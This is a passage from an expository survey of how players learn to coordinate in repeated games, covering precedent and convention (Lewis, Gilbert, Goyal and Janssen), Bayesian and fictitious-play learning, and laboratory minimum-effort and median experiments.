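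Wait-or-move is fast even when there are many options. With k options, it takes 3 − 2/k rounds on average, because the players always need the first round and need two more on average if it fails. This comes to 2.8 rounds for ten options and 2.98 for a hundred, whereas players who chose at random every round would average ten and a hundred. Kuusisto and Rönnholm show that wait-or-move averages fewer than three rounds in all two-player games in which both players simply win or lose together, including games where several different pairs of choices win.

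Even when players match quickly on average, a rule that treats them alike can guarantee a match only if the number of options is odd. With an odd number k, players who keep trying unused options match within (k + 1)/2 rounds, because each failure uses up two options until only one is left. With an even number, unlike an odd one, every option can have a mirror image. For every choice the rule allows one player, it allows the other the mirror-image choice, so the two can keep making mirror-image choices forever without matching.

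When the number of options is odd and at least seven, players have to decide whether they prefer the earliest guaranteed match or the lowest average number of rounds. With nine options, loop avoidance guarantees a match by the fifth round but takes 3⅔ rounds on average, while wait-or-move takes 2 7/9 on average but doesn't guarantee a match. Kuusisto and Rönnholm argue that rational players should adopt the best rule wherever there is only one. That seems right for players who know they share the same aim, but "match as soon as possible" could mean either the lowest average or the earliest guarantee.

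### Telling the players apart

The players have so far relied on a difference between the options, but a difference between the players would work equally well. In *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm consider groups with a known order of seniority. If two people choose different doors, the senior one stays and the junior one joins her, so they match by the second round. With n players who can all see each other's choices, the same method takes at most n rounds.

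The players don't even need to know who is who if one is more patient. Suppose one will stay at an unsuccessful door for two rounds and the other for five. The first moves after two rounds, and they match in the third. Neither has to know the other's limit. But if both limits are the same, they may move at the same time and miss each other again. Goranko and colleagues suggest that different levels of patience resolve many everyday cases, including the one on the pavement.

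Designers can give machines different limits on purpose, but they may also make machines too alike by accident. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers with the same pseudorandom number generator could keep switching choices at the same time forever. Similar symmetries cause problems for programs that learn to coordinate through training.

Adding a third person can also help. Three people choosing at random between two places all meet in the first round only one time in four. Otherwise, two are together and one is alone. The person who is alone then moves while the others stay, so all three are together by the second round. Two people choosing between two places can't guarantee this.

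All of these methods require players to observe some of what the others do, because memory helps only when it contains something both players can use. If two people are looking for each other among three places and each remembers only their own visits, they may keep moving and never meet, however patient they are.

### Can people find the best rule?

Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, tested whether people can use one round of a coordination game to match in the next. They found evidence of optimal learning only when they limited the mental demands of the task and the information players received. Irrelevant information and a more complex task both hindered learning. Even when the optimal strategy was unique, people did not always use it.

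Many facts in a game's history may not help the players coordinate. Each player can see where she went, where her partner went and which options remain, but she must notice which of these facts leads both of them to the same place and believe that her partner will notice it too.

*Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) used a disk divided into five equal sectors, two black and three white, to separate these two difficulties. The disk had two identical sides, and the experimenters turned and flipped it at random between players, so nobody could identify a sector with words like "top" or "left". Two players won if they picked the same sector. In one version, a single white sector lay between the two black ones, and it was the only sector that both players could identify for certain. Picking a black one would match at best half the time.

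On a blank disk, players who mismatched in the first round would be in much the same position, with two sectors marked and three unmarked. Because the sectors lie in a circle, the two marks single out one of the unmarked sectors, and players who notice this could match there in the second round. With five unordered options, matching can take three rounds.

Some participants played with a partner, while others played alone and had to pick the same sector twice. On their first choice, 18 of the 30 people playing alone took the distinct sector, compared with 23 of the 60 people with a partner. Many people therefore failed to find the answer even when they only had to predict themselves, and others seem to have found it but doubted that a partner would.

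Their doubts were reasonable up to a point. If a share q of partners choose the distinct sector and the rest pick a black one at random, the distinct sector matches with probability q and each black sector with probability (1 − q)/2, so the distinct sector is better only if q is above one third. But players who saw that the distinct sector was the answer and avoided it were too pessimistic, because with the first choices people made, it would have matched a randomly chosen partner about 38 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for each black sector.

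When the two black sectors were next to each other, the distinct sector was the white one opposite them, and people found it much less often. Only 8 of 30 chose it when playing with themselves and 4 of 30 when playing with a partner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rearranging the sectors was enough to hide the solution from most participants, although a perfect reasoner would find both versions equally easy.

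Players can also learn from a partner's earlier decision about whether to play at all. In one version, participants could skip the disk and take an outside payment worth at least as much as they could expect from picking black sectors. Of 100 participants, 34 chose the disk, and 27 of those took the distinct sector. In other versions, only one player in each pair had this choice. When both knew about it, 45 of the 77 players without a choice took the distinct sector. When the roles were private, so that choosing the disk could not signal anything, 18 of 80 did. A player who turned down the payment gave her partner reason to think she had understood the game.

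The game with two options is easier for people to reason about. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey studied pairs who had to find compatible platforms without knowing which ones matched. Each player had two platforms and decided in each round whether to stay or switch. The experimenters let players choose a probability of switching, so they could observe how people randomised instead of inferring it from a series of choices.

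When compatible platforms always succeeded, players could infer from a failure that exactly one of them had to switch. Their average probability of switching was close to the theoretical prediction, and it fell, as predicted, when switching was costly. A switching cost adds some conflict of interest because each player would rather the other switched. After a success, most players stayed where they were, but some occasionally switched. Those who did tended to score lower on a test of cognitive reflection, and they switched less as they gained experience.

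People found it harder to keep a match when even compatible platforms sometimes failed. They were more likely to leave a pairing they knew was compatible after one or more failures, even though those failures were bad luck and leaving could only do harm. Some pairs may still have learned from how they lost a match. If one player leaves and the other stays, their histories differ, so they can tell which of them should move next. Ballard and Boosey found some evidence that players in the version without random failures used this difference as a precedent.

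## Is it rational to repeat what worked?

Most of the people in Ballard and Boosey's experiment stayed where they had succeeded, which seems reasonable. But some philosophers and economists deny that two perfectly rational players who have matched at a door have a reason to return to it, if they can count only on each other's rationality. If they are right, intended cooperation requires more than a lucky match and a good memory.

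### Lewis on precedent

The best-known defence of precedent is in the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls once ended without warning after three minutes. The original caller then rang back while the other person waited, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well. A convention, in Lewis's sense, is a stable pattern of matching choices that each person follows because the others do, even though another pattern would also have worked.

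Lewis thought that the last solution stands out simply because it was the last one, which makes precedent a kind of focal point. People may tend to repeat a success when they have no strong reason to do otherwise. Someone without this tendency may still suspect that her partner has it, or that her partner suspects it of her, and either suspicion gives her a reason to repeat the same choice. As Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis takes the tendency as a fact about people and doesn't try to prove that it is rational.

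Even a weak tendency to repeat can make repeating rational. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her partner will return to the door out of habit, and that otherwise he will toss a coin. She then expects him to return with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so she should return too. If he thinks the same about her, both return for certain, although neither has the habit.

### Gilbert's objection

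Gilbert (1990), in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, argued that a successful precedent does not help players who have only their rationality to go on. For the two doors, her objection runs as follows:

1. The match changed neither the doors nor the payoffs, so returning is better for a player only if her partner returns.
2. A rational player will therefore return only if she has reason to expect him to.
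3. He is in the same position, and will return only if he has reason to expect her to.
4. Neither has any other reason to return.
5. When she looks for a reason to expect him back, she finds only his expectation about her. That depends on what she is going to do, which she has not yet decided.

Both players remember the match and know that the other remembers it, but this doesn't show that repeating it is rational. She can work out that he will return to the same door if he expects her to, and that he knows the same about her, but every further step contains another "if". The same reasoning would support changing doors if both players expected to change. This circularity makes Hi-Lo hard to explain, and the first round doesn't remove it.

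Lewis would reject the fourth premise, because a habit of repeating successes gives us a reason to expect someone to return that doesn't depend on what he expects. Gilbert's argument seems sound for the players she describes, who have no such habits and don't suspect each other of having them, but it doesn't establish whether real people are like them. Gilbert concluded that rational expectations may require something like the commitments people make in an agreement.

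### Stay or take turns?

Goyal and Janssen argue that even players who are determined to follow precedent can't tell from a match what the precedent is. After one match at Door 1, "stay here" and "change doors every round" both fit what has happened. Either rule would win every later round if both players followed it, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. If one player stays and the other changes doors, they miss each other in the next round.

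More matches don't remove the difficulty. A second match at Door 1 rules out changing doors every round, but "two rounds at each door" still fits. After a hundred matches at Door 1, "a hundred rounds at each door" still fits. However long the history, infinitely many rules fit it but lead to different choices in future rounds.

When the players separate, they gain new information, because one of them moved and the other did not. They could now adopt the rule that whoever moved comes back, but the rule that whoever stayed follows would work just as well.

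Traffic is a less artificial example. Sugden lists three conventions that drivers have used at crossroads: priority goes to the car that will arrive first, the car on the more important road, or the car coming from the right. If a newcomer sees a car arrive first from the right, on the main road, and go ahead, all three conventions fit what she saw. She still doesn't know what to do when a car approaches from the right on a side road.

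The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about science. Suppose every emerald examined before some time *t* has been green. Something is "grue" if people examine it before *t* and find it green, or examine it later and find it blue. Every emerald so far has also been grue, so the same evidence seems to support predicting that the next one, examined after *t*, will be blue. Nobody believes this, but it is hard to find a general rule that permits predicting green and forbids predicting blue. Residents of Oberlin could likewise have described their custom as "the caller rings back until *t*, and waits after that".

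Goyal and Janssen turn this into a game in which the players' vocabularies differ. One player calls the options TOP and BOTTOM. The other calls them TOTTOM and BOP, where TOTTOM means what the first player calls TOP until time *t* and what she calls BOTTOM afterwards. If they match at time *t* and both decide to repeat the same action, they will fail to match in the next round, and each can accuse the other of having changed. Teaching both players both languages doesn't solve the problem, because each must still guess which language the other will use.

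Lewis had anticipated this problem. He wrote that there are "always innumerable alternative analogies" between a new case and old ones, and that precedents would be worthless if people did not mostly notice the same few. Sugden defends this answer by arguing that conventions, unlike the colour of emeralds, depend on what people predict. A convention continues in whatever way people expect it to, so if nearly everyone finds "the caller rings back" the natural description, anyone who relies on it will usually succeed. Sugden developed the argument in *Salience, inductive reasoning and the emergence of conventions*, where he calls this sort of reasoning "pragmatically rational". It works only for people who find the same things natural.

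### A player who learns and one who never does

Perhaps the players don't need to settle on a rule in advance. Each could start with several guesses about the other and revise them as they play. A Bayesian player gives a probability, called a prior, to each strategy her partner might be using. After every round, she rules out the strategies that are inconsistent with his choice and raises the probabilities of those that predicted it best.

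Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that learning from past play can work in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows her own payoffs and chooses a best reply to her beliefs about the other's strategy. The proof assumes that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using. As play continues, strategies that predict something different lose probability, so the probability given to the true strategy grows, even if it started very small. The players eventually predict each other accurately, and since both choose best replies, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

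An example from Goyal and Janssen shows how much depends on that grain. Adapted to the doors, it starts just after the first match. He is in fact going to return to the same door in every round. She doesn't know this, and her prior is:

- He returns for ever, with probability α.
- He leaves at once and never comes back, with probability 1/2 − α.
- He returns once and then leaves for good, with probability 1/3.
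- He returns twice and then leaves for good, with probability 1/9, and so on, each further return being a third as likely as the one before.

The probabilities add up to 1. None of these strategies depends on what she does, so in each round she should simply go where he is more likely to be. After he has returned *n* times, with *n* at least 1, the chance that he returns again is

(α + ½ × 3⁻ⁿ) / (α + ½ × 3¹⁻ⁿ).

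| Times he has returned since the match | Chance of another return if α = 0.05 | Chance of another return if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

With α at 5 percent, she goes back once, wrongly expects him to leave in each of the next two rounds, and then returns for good. With α at zero, she goes to the other door and misses him in every round. Each time he returns, she rules out one strategy, but the remaining strategies always make it twice as likely as not that he is about to leave. Someone watching would soon conclude that he was staying put, but she can't, because she gave that possibility a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

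He may be just as rational as she is. Suppose his prior mirrors hers, so that he always thinks it twice as likely as not that she is about to come back. He then stays where he is to meet her, while she stays away to meet him. Goyal and Janssen find that such a pair satisfies even the standard of "sophisticated learning" proposed by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, because each can consistently forecast that the other will see the advantage of moving.

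### How much does the theorem assume?

The grain of truth requirement is demanding because a player cannot give positive probability to every strategy her partner might use. She can give it only to strategies that would fit in a numbered list, even an endless one, and her partner has too many for any such list. Just the strategies that ignore her choices include one for every infinite sequence of doors. Kalai and Lehrer's full theorem uses a weaker condition, under which she must only give positive probability to whatever has a positive probability of happening, but Goyal and Janssen argue that the same difficulty returns. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, call this condition "a coordination assumption on beliefs". They also show that it does not ensure even approximate equilibrium in long but finite games.

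The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players will match. Its equilibria are equilibria of the whole repeated game, and one of them is for both players to choose by coin toss in every round. Each could learn that the other has a 50 percent chance of choosing each door, and they would still miss half the time. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed that play need not even come close to an exact equilibrium, as opposed to an approximate one.

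### Nachbar's evil twin

A cautious player who considers a wide range of strategies, rather than guessing one, can still rule out the strategy the other player uses. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that in many repeated games, if both players hold suitably diverse beliefs and choose best replies to them, each uses a strategy that the other was certain would not be used.

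Suppose each player thinks that the other tosses a weighted coin in every round, and tries to learn its weight. She watches where he goes and chooses the door he has used more often. But then she is responding to his record, not tossing a coin as he assumes, and he is doing the same to her.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalised the result. It considers three conditions on a player's beliefs and a set of strategies: the set is diverse, she can learn to predict any partner who uses a strategy from it, and it contains a best reply to her beliefs. In a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three conditions. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) explains the conflict with an "evil twin". For any strategy without randomness that she might use at the doors, a diverse set includes a partner who always goes to the door she doesn't choose. If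 she could learn to predict him, she would want to follow him, so her original strategy would not be a best reply.

Norman replies that in a coordination game this partner is harming himself too, because he loses every round that she loses. If he were learning and choosing best replies, he would stop avoiding her. Rational players therefore only need to be able to learn the kind of play that rational players produce. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, the twin has good reason to behave as he does, so Nachbar's problem remains. In coordination games it mostly doesn't arise. Two players who each take the other for a weighted coin are wrong while they are learning, but if they settle on one door, their beliefs become true, because each then behaves exactly like a coin that always lands the same way up.

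This shows that rational learning can happen in coordination games, but not that it will. In one of Norman's examples, both players know that neither strategy depends on more than a fixed number of past rounds, and they begin by treating all such strategies as equally likely. If that number is large enough, they have nearly optimal strategies that lead them to match and that each can learn to predict. But they must know the limit itself, not just that one exists. Otherwise, a strategy that had looked familiar could always do something new later.

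Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses these theorems to argue that agents built on language models will approach equilibrium in repeated games. This proof also has to assume suitable beliefs (a grain of truth), and it leaves out the games in which Norman still finds a conflict.

### Replies to the objection

Team reasoning avoids Gilbert's circle when the pair has only one best plan, as it does with three unordered options. With two doors, keeping to the same door and alternating between the two are equally good plans. Goyal and Janssen find similar ties with four options and with six or more. Two team reasoners with perfect goodwill can therefore follow different plans.

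The obvious way to break the tie is to choose the simplest rule, and "stay" seems simpler than any rule for changing doors. Goyal and Janssen object that this makes simplicity a focal point among rules, so it only moves the coordination problem back a stage. They are right, but the problem may be much easier at that stage, because most people would probably agree that "stay" is simpler than "a hundred rounds at each door", whereas nothing distinguishes the two doors at the start. The players also don't need to be certain of each other. If a player only has to predict whether her partner will stay or move in the next round, staying is better for her when she thinks he is more than 50 percent likely to stay. The argument is weakened by the fact that simplicity depends on language, since a speaker who had grown up with TOTTOM and BOP would find them simple too.

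Weirich (2018), in *Coordination and Hyperrationality*, accepts Gilbert's conclusion for "hyperrational" players but not for rational players in general. Rationality often permits several choices without requiring any of them, and he argues that fully rational players may use this freedom to coordinate without jointly accepting any principle directing them to. At the doors, a player who has no better reason to go elsewhere may rationally return without proving that returning is the only rational choice. Weirich's claim that such players may coordinate is compatible with Gilbert's claim that their rationality does not ensure it.

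### When what worked is second best

Players who learn to repeat a success may repeat the one with the lower payoff. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) consider a repeated game of Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 2 for matching on High and 1 for matching on Low. However often the game is repeated, it remains an equilibrium for both players to choose Low every time, whatever has happened before.

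A player might try to teach her partner to choose High by choosing it herself until he follows. If this takes *k* rounds, she gets 0 instead of 1 in each of them, and 2 instead of 1 in every round after that. Teaching him raises her expected total payoff if δᵏ is greater than one half, where δ is the chance of another round. When δ is five in six, she gains if teaching takes at most three rounds. But if he is certain that she will go back to Low, he has no reason to follow her.

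Aumann and Sorin therefore add a little doubt about whether the other player is rational. Each player allows a small chance that the other is an automaton with a fixed strategy that depends only on a limited number of recent rounds. The possible automata must include every one that always makes the same choice. A player who keeps choosing High can then pass for an automaton that always does so, and her partner will want to find out whether she is one and choose High himself. If the game is long enough, the players patient enough and the doubt small enough, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise yields close to 2 per round.

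The result depends on the automata having short memories. If a player might punish a single experiment for ever, her partner would be afraid to try High. The result also fails when players randomise, even in a game where one pair of choices pays both players 1 and every other pair pays nothing. Because Aumann and Sorin study equilibria, they assume that each player's strategy is already a best reply to the other's. They show that a particular kind of doubt can rule out a bad convention, but they don't explain how two strangers come to have any convention.

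### What must players share?

Goyal and Janssen conclude that learning to coordinate always rests on some earlier convention. They follow the philosopher Joseph Agassi, who thought that social scientists should assume some coordination in order to explain more of it, without hoping to explain all of it from individual rationality. In the doors example, this convention could be as slight as a shared belief that people who have just succeeded usually repeat what they did.

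A player's beliefs about her partner's strategy can also be fairly vague. Goyal and Janssen mention later results by Kalai, Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky, in which those beliefs need only give some probability to strategies close to the true one. The player can then learn to predict the near future but not the distant future. That may be enough in a pure coordination game, because she can match her partner in the next round without knowing what her partner will do a thousand rounds later.

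Philosophers disagree about whether the players must also reason in the same way. Many readers of Lewis think his theory requires it. Campigotto (2020), in *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions*, argues that the players' expectations only need to fit together, even if some of their beliefs about each other are false. He imagines Alice and Bob, who meet by accident in a bar and then return every week without arranging to. Alice thinks they are both there for the company. Bob is in love with her and hopes she will change her mind. She is wrong about why he comes, but because he comes every week, nothing corrects her.

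Two players at the doors could misunderstand each other in the same way. One may return to the same door because that is the simplest plan, and the other because she thinks he acts out of habit. They will keep matching as long as both expect the same door next time. A first match alone cannot create that shared expectation, and players who extend the pattern differently may have to fail to match a few times before they form it.

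## What happens when groups repeat a coordination game?

People who repeat a coordination game in the laboratory usually come to expect the same thing of each other. In large groups, they often come to expect the worst available outcome.

### Large groups and pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studied a stag hunt with seven levels of effort, now known as the minimum-effort game. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. Her payoff is $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus $0.10 times her own number. Any effort above the group's minimum is therefore wasted. The table gives her payoff for three of the seven numbers.

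| Her choice | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium for each of the seven numbers, and all players prefer the one where everyone chooses 7. But a player who chooses 7 earns only 10 cents if even one other person chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees her 70 cents. If she considers only those two numbers, 7 pays more on average when the chance that everyone else will choose it is above one half. With one partner, she must be more than 50 percent sure that he will choose 7, but with fourteen others who choose independently, she must be more than 95 percent sure of each.

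Students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16 for ten rounds, and the experimenters announced the minimum after each round. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 31 percent chose an effort of 7 in the first round and only 2 percent chose 1, but by the tenth round 72 percent chose 1. From the fourth round on, the minimum was 1 in all seven groups.

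The students had not misunderstood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that 7 could never pay less than another number, 84 percent chose 7 at once and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84 percent were down at 1 within five rounds. Several rounds of almost universal high effort were therefore not enough of a precedent once high effort became risky again. (The few who held out below 7 may have mattered, since one of them was enough to lower the minimum that a whole group heard.)

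Some of the same students then played the same game in pairs. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best equilibrium, although their members had just seen their large groups fail. When the students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

A player with a fixed partner can gain by teaching him to choose a higher number. If he chooses 1, choosing 7 instead of 1 costs her 60 cents in that round, but she gains 60 cents in every later round in which both choose 7. In a group of fifteen, nobody can raise the minimum alone. When partners change each round, the person who learns from her example plays the next round with somebody else. Crawford thinks that only the players in fixed pairs used the game's history to influence their partners, while everyone else used it mainly to predict what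 others would choose.

Weber also collected results from several experiments with seven levels of effort, which show how quickly success disappears as groups grow.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in round five | Minimum of 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

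Firms and communities much larger than this do coordinate, and Weber suggests that they do so by starting small. He had two people play until they were used to choosing high numbers, then added others, mostly one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. Three of those groups kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to twelve members and for at least two rounds at that size. Two more kept a minimum of 3 or higher. In all five groups that started with twelve people, the minimum fell to 1.

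In three further sessions, the newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds, and the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time each group had eight members. So the founders' success helped only when the newcomers knew about it. Even then it did not always help, because three of the nine informed groups had also fallen to a minimum of 1 by the time they reached full size.

### When the first round decides

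Large groups do not always settle on the lowest choice. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) replaced the minimum with the median, the middle choice when all are ranked. Nine players again chose from 1 to 7. In the main version, each earned $0.60 plus $0.10 times the median, minus $0.05 times the square of the difference between her choice and the median. Players still earned $1.30 each if all chose 7 and $0.70 each if all chose 1, but one cautious player could no longer spoil the result for everyone.

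In all twelve trials, which included versions with different payoffs, the players converged on the median of their own first round. That median became the rule for every later round, although nobody had planned it or argued for it. In the main version, only 15 percent of players chose 7 in the first round, and all six groups settled on a lower number.

In a later experiment by the same team, eighteen people bid before each round for the nine places in the game. In all eight groups the price rose to a level that the players could recover only if everyone chose 7, and within three to five rounds everyone did. A high bid shows the other players what the bidder expects, much as turning down the outside payment did in Blume and Gneezy's experiment with the disk. Repetition alone had made play in the median groups predictable but not efficient, and adding the auction made it efficient.

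### Why effort falls

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, explains both patterns with one simple account of how people adjust. Players' first choices vary because they are unsure what the others will do. After each round, each player moves part of the way from her last choice towards the number the experimenters announced. She also deviates slightly from this rule, up or down, because people read the same evidence differently. These deviations die away as the players gain experience, and the group settles.

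Without this straying, everyone would move only part of the way towards the last minimum, so nobody would go below it and the minimum could never fall. In the experiment, it fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it could have fallen.

Crawford compares the large-group game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone has arrived. All the members would like it to start on time, but none wants to wait for the others. Somebody is always a little late, so the others come later next time, and somebody is later still. Eventually the members learn to predict when the others will arrive, but by then they all come at a later time than any of them would have chosen.

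The size of the effect depends on how far the announced number tends to lie from the centre of the group. If fifteen people's choices scatter around an average in a bell curve, the lowest will lie about 1.74 standard deviations below it. Crawford estimated that players in the large groups started from an average of 5.45 and moved about a quarter of the way towards the minimum each time. When the standard deviation is one level of effort, the average therefore falls by about 0.25 × 1.74 = 0.44 of a level per round. He put the sum of the standard deviations over all the rounds at 10 or more, which brings the group down to

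5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10

or lower. The median of a bell curve lies at its centre, so high and low choices cancel out and the group has no tendency to move. Random pairs behave in the same way, because each player meets a sample of the population and seldom its most cautious member.

Crawford took the starting points and speeds of adjustment from the same experiments he was explaining, so the close fit is not an independent prediction. His account of the direction of the drift is more convincing, because it depends only on the announced statistic and the size of the group. His estimates also suggest that the first round constrained the median groups less than one would infer from their ending at their first median in all twelve trials. In the main version of his model, the first median accounts for only 46 percent of the variance in where the simulated groups end up.

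### Repeating what paid

The players in Crawford's model do some simple reasoning about what the others will do. In reinforcement learning, a player just repeats actions that have worked well for her, and she doesn't need to know what her partner is doing or even that she has a partner.

One simple version gives each option a score. The learner chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the total score, then adds what she earns to the score of the option she chose. Suppose two such learners at the two identical doors start with a score of 1 for each door. Each is equally likely to choose either door until they first match, because a miss pays nothing and changes no score. After a match at Door 1, a person who understood the game would stay there, but each learner now has scores of 2 and 1 and returns with probability 2/3. The chance of another match is therefore (2/3)² +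 (1/3)² = 5/9. After ten matches at Door 1, each returns with probability 11/12 and the chance of a match is 85 percent.

People in the minimum-effort experiments also learned faster than they would have from the results of their own choices alone. Crawford finds that a leading model of such learning, by the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, adjusts about ten times too slowly, and that changing its settings does not fix this. The model did much better when Roth let each simulated player also learn from the most successful choice in the group. This is close to giving the players an understanding of the payoffs, which the students evidently had.

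Even a rough model of people can help researchers design experiments. Myung and Romero (2010) built computational agents that behave much as people do in repeated coordination games, including the minimum-effort game. They used simulated experiments with these agents to generate hypotheses, then tested the hypotheses on people in the laboratory.

### Replying to past frequencies

In fictitious play, each player also predicts what her partner will do. She counts how often he has chosen each option, treats those proportions as the probabilities of his next choice, and plays her best reply. Like the learners in Nachbar's problem, she assumes that he chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The name dates from 1951, when the mathematician George Brown imagined players running through the rounds in their heads.

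If two players using fictitious play choose the same door in the first round, each player's count of the other's choices favours that door, and both keep choosing it from then on. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, Boutilier (2013) describes two agents who start with no expectation either way and choose different options. Each then expects the other to repeat his choice and switches to match it, so they miss again. Their counts are now even, and if they break the tie at random, they have a new chance to match. Boutilier notes that such players are virtually certain to coordinate eventually.

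But the tie may never occur. Suppose each player begins with a hunch about the other that counts as half an observation. She suspects he will take Door 2, and he suspects she will take Door 1.

| Round | Her count of his choices (Door 1, Door 2) | She takes | His count of her choices (Door 1, Door 2) | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, ½ | Door 2 | ½, 0 | Door 1 |
| 2 | 1, ½ | Door 1 | ½, 1 | Door 2 |
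| 3 | 1, 1½ | Door 2 | 1½, 1 | Door 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1½ | Door 1 | 1½, 2 | Door 2 |

The counts always differ by a half, so neither player ever tosses a coin, and they miss each other in every round. Their beliefs still seem to improve, as each correctly comes to think that the other uses both doors equally often. But both players switch doors every round, and they don't detect this easily predictable pattern because the counts leave out the order of choices. Although the two reinforcement learners know less and think less, they cannot get caught in this way because they keep choosing partly at random.

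### Errors that move a whole population

Random choice can also move a population from one convention to another. In separate 1993 papers, the economist Peyton Young and the team of Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied populations whose members usually give the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally choose at random. A population that never made these random errors would keep any convention it settled on. When errors do occur, every convention eventually breaks down, and the population spends most of its time in the one that takes the most simultaneous errors to upset.

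In the harder of Duffy and Fehr's stag hunts, a lone defector gets 15 cents, and a player should cooperate only if she is more than two-thirds sure that her partner will cooperate. In a population of thirty who meet at random, it takes about ten simultaneous errors to turn general cooperation into general defection, but about twenty to turn defection back into cooperation. If errors are rare, ten at once are far more likely than twenty, so in the long run the population will nearly always be defecting.

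Defection is the risk-dominant equilibrium here, meaning it is the better choice for a player who has no idea what her partner will do. If her partner decides by tossing a coin, defecting earns 12.5 cents on average and cooperating earns 10. In simple games between random pairs, the risk-dominant convention is usually the one that survives, even when another would pay everybody more.

Reaching the long run can take an extremely long time. If each of the thirty people errs 1 percent of the time, ten or more will err in the same round about once in four trillion rounds. Crawford remarks that no amount of real data can refute a prediction about the long run. He also reports an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed that the result depends on errors being equally likely under every convention. If people make fewer mistakes under some conventions than others, a suitable pattern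 of errors can make any stable convention the one that lasts.

In the minimum-effort game, the theory predicts the lowest effort for every group of three or more. This matches the experiments with large groups, but some groups of three in Weber's table reached 7, while no group of six did. The theory also assumes that people never stop making errors, whereas the students' choices settled down. It seems better suited to customs in populations that people keep joining and leaving.

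Coordination also depends on whether people meet in pairs or all together. Crawford compares two versions of a stag hunt in which a stag hunter gets 2 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if his partners let him down, while a rabbit hunter always gets 1. When the members of a large population meet in pairs, hunting stag is the better choice as long as fewer than half of them hunt rabbits. When the stag hunt needs everyone, a single rabbit hunter makes it fail, and the others then do better to hunt rabbits too.

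### Taking turns

When Chris and Pat repeat the battle of the sexes, always going to the opera is an equilibrium, but Chris then gets 2 every time and Pat only 1. If they alternate between the opera and the truck rally, each averages 1.5, which splits the same total evenly. People who play this game repeatedly with the same partner often settle into taking turns.

Taking turns breaks down under fictitious play, in which each player expects the other to choose each event as often as in the past. After many rounds of taking turns, Chris has seen Pat at each event half the time. The opera is therefore worth 2 × ½ = 1 to him and the rally only ½, so he goes to the opera even when it is Pat's turn. Pat makes the same calculation and goes to the rally. Each will give way only after seeing the other choose his or her own favourite more than two-thirds of the time. If one of them gives way first,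 they meet at the other's favourite event and keep meeting there, because every meeting strengthens their expectation of the next.

Reinforcement learners fail for a related reason. They track the total payoff from each event but not where the couple went last time. If Chris and Pat each choose the opera half the time without regard to the last round, they meet in only half the rounds.

Traffic lights solve a similar problem. In another of Crawford's examples, two drivers reach a crossing, and both do well only if one goes and the other stops. If drivers can't tell their roles apart, half the population ends up going and half stopping, so two who meet at random coordinate half the time. With a traffic light, drivers can do more than always go or always stop. They can also follow the rule "go on green, stop on red" or its opposite, and if everyone follows the same one of these two rules, drivers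 coordinate every time. Chris and Pat can use the last round as their signal. If both follow the rule "go wherever we did not meet last time", they both know whose turn it is.

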